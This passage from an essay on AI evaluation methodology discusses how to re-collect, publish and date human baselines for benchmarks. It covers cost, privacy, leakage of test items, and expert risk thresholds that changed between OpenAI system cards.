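The most common objection to collecting a new baseline is cost, but giving each person a random subset of the questions avoids much of it. In the invented 400-question test, 50 people gave 20,000 answers. If 40 new people each take a random 50 questions from the current version, they give a tenth as many answers, and their average has a margin of about plus or minus four points. This new average replaces the whole 19-point sum, because the new people take today's questions under today's scoring. The second model's score of 79% would be a clear lead if they averaged 72%, but if they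 averaged 77%, it would remain uncertain whether the model was ahead.

The saving is smaller when each person's work is expensive. Re-testing a quarter of TasteVal's 24 experts would still cost about $55,000, and the standard error would be twice as large as with all 24. Re-testing may also be a waste if the benchmark will soon stop being useful. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the four laboratory-skills tests because models may be close to the highest scores the tests can measure. STREAM allows for this by accepting a report without a human baseline if weaker models have already scored well above experts.

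Saving the answers takes much less work than collecting them. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* points out that evaluators have already generated the models' responses, so the extra work is mostly conversion and checking. The same is true of human answers.

Privacy is a more serious problem with small groups, because colleagues might recognise one of 12 specialists from their field, employer and career history. Publishing only the share of people who got each question right protects participants and still lets others drop faulty questions and recompute the average. It doesn't show how much individuals differed, but researchers could get that information through restricted access.

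Publishing details of a test can also help developers train for it. SecureBio reports only summary statistics so that developers can't optimise for specific tasks. The item-level paper suggests withholding some items, checking who gets access, or releasing items after a delay, but says nobody has yet established how well these safeguards work. A simpler option for human results is to publish them by question number, without the questions. A reader would learn that 20% of people got question 4 right, but wouldn't see the question.

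For some tests, a fresh group of comparable experts may not exist. SecureBio's World-Class Bio, for example, covers knowledge that only a handful of specialists in the world have. An evaluator can then keep the old score and its records, or ask experts what score would be worrying, as OpenAI did for its newer tests. But such a threshold is an opinion about risk, not a measurement of people, and it can change. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 2026) sets thresholds of 50% for a protein-binding test and 80% for a DNA-design test, while the September card gives the past thresholds as 30% and 90%. GPT-6 Astra scored 0% and 11%, so the difference didn't affect the verdict, but it could have for a stronger model.

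Labeling every human line with its date would make such changes visible. The label should also name the group and the version of the test. OSWorld's, for example, would be "students, 2024, original test". OpenAI already keeps a dated list of corrections at the top of the Astra card, including revised scores for the model on HealthBench, and corrections to human scores could be listed the same way.

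If a claim fails the bounding test and nobody can re-test people, the chart should keep the human line only beside the older models that took the same test as the people. The line should stop at the date when that test changed, and the newer models' scores can continue without it.
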